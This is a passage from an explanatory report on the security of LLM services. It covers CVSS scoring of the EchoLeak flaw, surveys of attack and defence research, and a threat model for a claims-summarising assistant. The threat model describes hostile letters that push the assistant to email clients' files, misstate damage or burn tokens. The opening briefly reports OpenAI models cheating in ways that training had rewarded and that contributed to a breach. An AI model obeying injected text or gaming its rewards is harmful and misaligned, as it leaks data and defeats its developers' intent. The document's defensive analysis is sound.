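Such a record would show each company what to fix. Hugging Face had to close the flaws and replace credentials, while OpenAI had to isolate its tests better and find out why its models behaved this way. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company judged the breach as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which a list of stolen data would not have revealed.

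### How severity scores use three of the categories

Software makers commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. A base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage follows. Damage means loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the analyst rates each as none, low or high. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, these ratings count as 0, 0.22 and 0.56. The formula combines them as follows:

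Impact subscore = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

If all three ratings are "none", the subscore is zero. The whole score is then zero too, however easy the attack.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak at 9.3. Its published vector, the string of ratings behind the score, is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N.

| Part of the vector | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AV:N | The attacker can work over a network |
| AC:L | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
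| PR:N | The attacker needs no account or privileges |
| UI:N | No user has to do anything |
| S:C | The effects extend beyond the component with the flaw |
| C:H | High loss of confidentiality |
| I:L | Low loss of integrity |
| A:N | No loss of availability |

The impact subscore is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1), or about 0.66. Because the effects extend beyond the flawed component, version 3.1 uses a steeper formula, which gives an impact of 4.72. The four ratings for ease of attack give 3.89. Adding the two, multiplying by 1.08 and rounding up to one decimal place gives 9.3.

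Rating integrity as unaffected would lower the score to 8.6, so the redirection of the assistant, if that is what "I:L" stands for, adds only 0.7. The scope rating, which depends on where one trust boundary lies, matters more. Someone could argue that the damage stayed within the component's own authority because Copilot is supposed to read the company's documents, which would lower the score by 1.1 points to 8.2. The vector has no entry for the central fact that an outsider's text used an employee's permissions, since "PR:N" records only that the outsider needed none of their own.

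A stolen capability or an inflated bill can receive almost any score, depending on how broadly the analyst interprets the three properties. The next table uses the same formula and assumes that an attacker needs an ordinary account to distill the model but no account to plant a decoy. It also assumes that neither attack requires a user's help or affects anything beyond the component attacked.

| Loss | Strict reading | As a low loss | As a high loss |
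|---|---|---|---|
| Capability copied by distillation | 0.0 | 4.3 (confidentiality) | 6.5 (confidentiality) |
| Bill inflated by a decoy | 0.0 | 5.3 (availability) | 7.5 (availability) |

These scores don't depend on the amount of money lost, so a decoy that costs the furniture shop $100 scores the same as one that costs it $100,000. CVSS rates flaws in software, and distillation through a normal account may not exploit one. When a key is stolen from published code, the owner exposed it by mistake, and the gateway has no flaw to score.

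Customers can weight the three properties to suit their situation but cannot add a fourth. Version 4.0, from 2023, rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. This suits attacks like EchoLeak, although the damage is still described as a loss of one of the same three properties.

In 2025, OWASP began work on an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which starts from a CVSS score and adds factors such as an agent's autonomy and use of tools. This should help a company rank a flaw in an agent above the same flaw in a program that can only display text. It helps less with distillation or decoys, because it doesn't measure the value of what somebody copied or spent.

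A simple addition for cost would be to report the largest bill an attacker could run up per request and per day. Iyer and colleagues outline a benchmark that could supply these figures by recording the tokens, time and API charges for each request, and the number of requests the attacker can afford.

### What researchers have studied and tested

The 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded show which losses receive attention. A study can count under several goals, so the shares total more than 100%.

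| Goal | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural integrity | 53 | 44.2% |
| User and data confidentiality | 46 | 38.3% |
| Model and application confidentiality | 25 | 20.8% |
| Service integrity | 7 | 5.8% |
| Availability and cost | 5 | 4.2% |
| Accountability and provenance | 5 | 4.2% |

The last three goals together account for 16 studies, one of which belongs to two of them. None of the 50 defence studies in the collection targets availability and cost, partly because the coders classified each study only by its main contribution. Kumar and colleagues tested paraphrasing against decoys, and Shumailov and colleagues proposed a cut-off for sponge examples, but both papers were counted as attack studies.

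Sampling affects the other figures too. Zhou and colleagues searched four databases for work up to June 2026, then followed citations in both directions. Because they only sampled the literature on behavioural integrity, the real imbalance is probably larger than the table shows. The collection also underrepresents recent work, because new papers have few citations to follow. It has 55 studies from 2024 and only 28 from 2025.

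Researchers also test defences less realistically. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 included a commercial service, compared with 15 of the 50 defences. The gap may reflect limited access rather than negligence, because anyone with an account can attack an API, whereas many defences require changes that only the provider can make.

Standards bodies have a different blind spot from researchers. In their comparison of seven groups of frameworks and regulations, Zhou and colleagues rated a goal as covered if the document lists concrete threats or requirements, and partly covered if it offers only general governance or a neighbouring category. OWASP's list, MITRE ATLAS and the threat taxonomy of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, all cover the abuse of resources, for which the collection contains no defence. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for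 generative AI do not. (These are separate from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which has availability attacks as a class.)

None of the seven groups includes a requirement that customers can check what the provider serves. The EU AI Act requires resistance to poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, but only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk. Zhou and colleagues therefore rate its coverage of the first three goals in the table as partial.

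Benchmarks are narrower still. In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues compared six public benchmarks with a taxonomy of 507 entries (430 attack types and 77 methods for finding attacks). The benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells in the study's grid. HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful text, accounts for four. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test indirect injection against agents, account for the other two. The remaining three benchmarks cover no additional cells. None of the six tests service disruption, although the taxonomy has 27 entries for it.

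The 25% figure weights every cell equally. Weighting cells by their number of entries raises coverage to about 80%, because the benchmarks test what researchers write about most. Neither figure measures danger, since a cell can be full because jailbreaks are easy to vary and publish, and the researchers themselves wrote 106 of the 507 entries as placeholders for attacks that no paper in their collection mentions.

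The papers all came from one company's database of work in English. That database contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers that an independent survey cited, though the techniques in the other 18 appeared in the taxonomy through other papers. The audit also excludes training-time attacks and attacks that bypass the model's input, such as copying a weight file.

Baek and colleagues looked only at agents and found a similar concentration. Of 22 experimental studies that released code or data, most tested single agents, and attacks that involve many agents or long periods received less coverage. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both. Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten came from the same 22 studies, so the benchmarks do not independently confirm the pattern.

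It remains partly unclear whether different people would classify these attacks the same way. Two human coders chose the same cell of Iyer and colleagues' grid for 86.1% of a sample of 115 attacks. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on the exact taxonomy entry was 0.70, close to the lowest value Zhou and colleagues reported for their own coding.

Iyer and colleagues also had two language models classify the same 200 attacks. The models agreed on the target in 94.5% of cases but on both target and technique in only 80.5%, which suggests that it is easier to agree on what an attack harms than on how it works. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and one target accounts for 74.4% of the taxonomy, so the models might agree on the target fairly often by chance. The models also classified published descriptions, which usually explain what the attack does, whereas a company that has only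 a large invoice and unclear logs must work that out before it can classify the incident.

### A threat model for a document assistant

Someone protecting a particular service can avoid most of these disputes by starting from its assets. Suppose an insurance broker builds an assistant that summarises clients' claims. Staff upload letters and reports, and the assistant can search the broker's files and send email. The broker buys access to a commercial model through a reseller.

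Moia and colleagues include several such design choices in the threat analysis, such as where prompts come from, which resources the application can access and whether it shares infrastructure with others. In this case, the letters come from strangers, the assistant can access every client's file, and the server is shared. The table lists one likely attack for each main asset.

| Asset | Owner | Boundary | Property | Attack | Control |
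|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' files | The clients | Between trusted and untrusted text in the context | Confidentiality | A letter makes the assistant email other clients' files to an outsider | Allow email only to staff |
| Summaries | The broker | Between trusted and untrusted text in the context | Integrity | A letter makes the assistant misstate the damage | Show staff the passages behind each summary |
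| Budget | The broker | Between trusted and untrusted text in the context | Cost | A letter contains a decoy problem | Set a token quota for each task |
| Staff's questions | The broker | Between tenants | Confidentiality | Another of the reseller's customers tests guesses against a shared cache | Require separate caches |
| API key | The broker | Between caller and gateway | Authentication | A thief finds the key in published code | Limit spending and replace keys regularly |
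| Contracted model | The broker | Between customer and provider | Service integrity | The reseller substitutes a cheaper model | Compare its answers with the official API's |

The provider's weights are missing because the broker has no copy to protect. They would come first in the provider's own table.

The owner column determines whom the broker must tell. The broker has to inform other clients if a letter extracts their files, even though they may never have heard of the assistant, but it doesn't have to tell anyone if a decoy inflates the bill.

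The boundary column shows where one weakness allows several attacks. A single hostile letter could attempt the first three attacks in the table at once, so the broker should address those first. Restricting email is probably the best first step because it limits the worst outcome even if the model follows the letter's instructions. It doesn't protect the summaries or the budget, which need their own controls.

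Changing the system's design would change the table. Without the email tool, the first attack would need another way to send data out. If the broker bought directly from the provider, no reseller could swap the model, but the broker could no longer use the official API as an independent check on its supplier.

Controls can also interfere with one another. Only seven of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded involve more than one layer of a service, and none tests how defences at different layers work together, so the broker has to look for conflicts itself. For example, checking which model the reseller runs could expose clients' data. The test works best with prompts that resemble real traffic, but using the broker's own claims would send clients' letters through the reseller many times and also to a second service. The broker could use invented claims in the same style instead.
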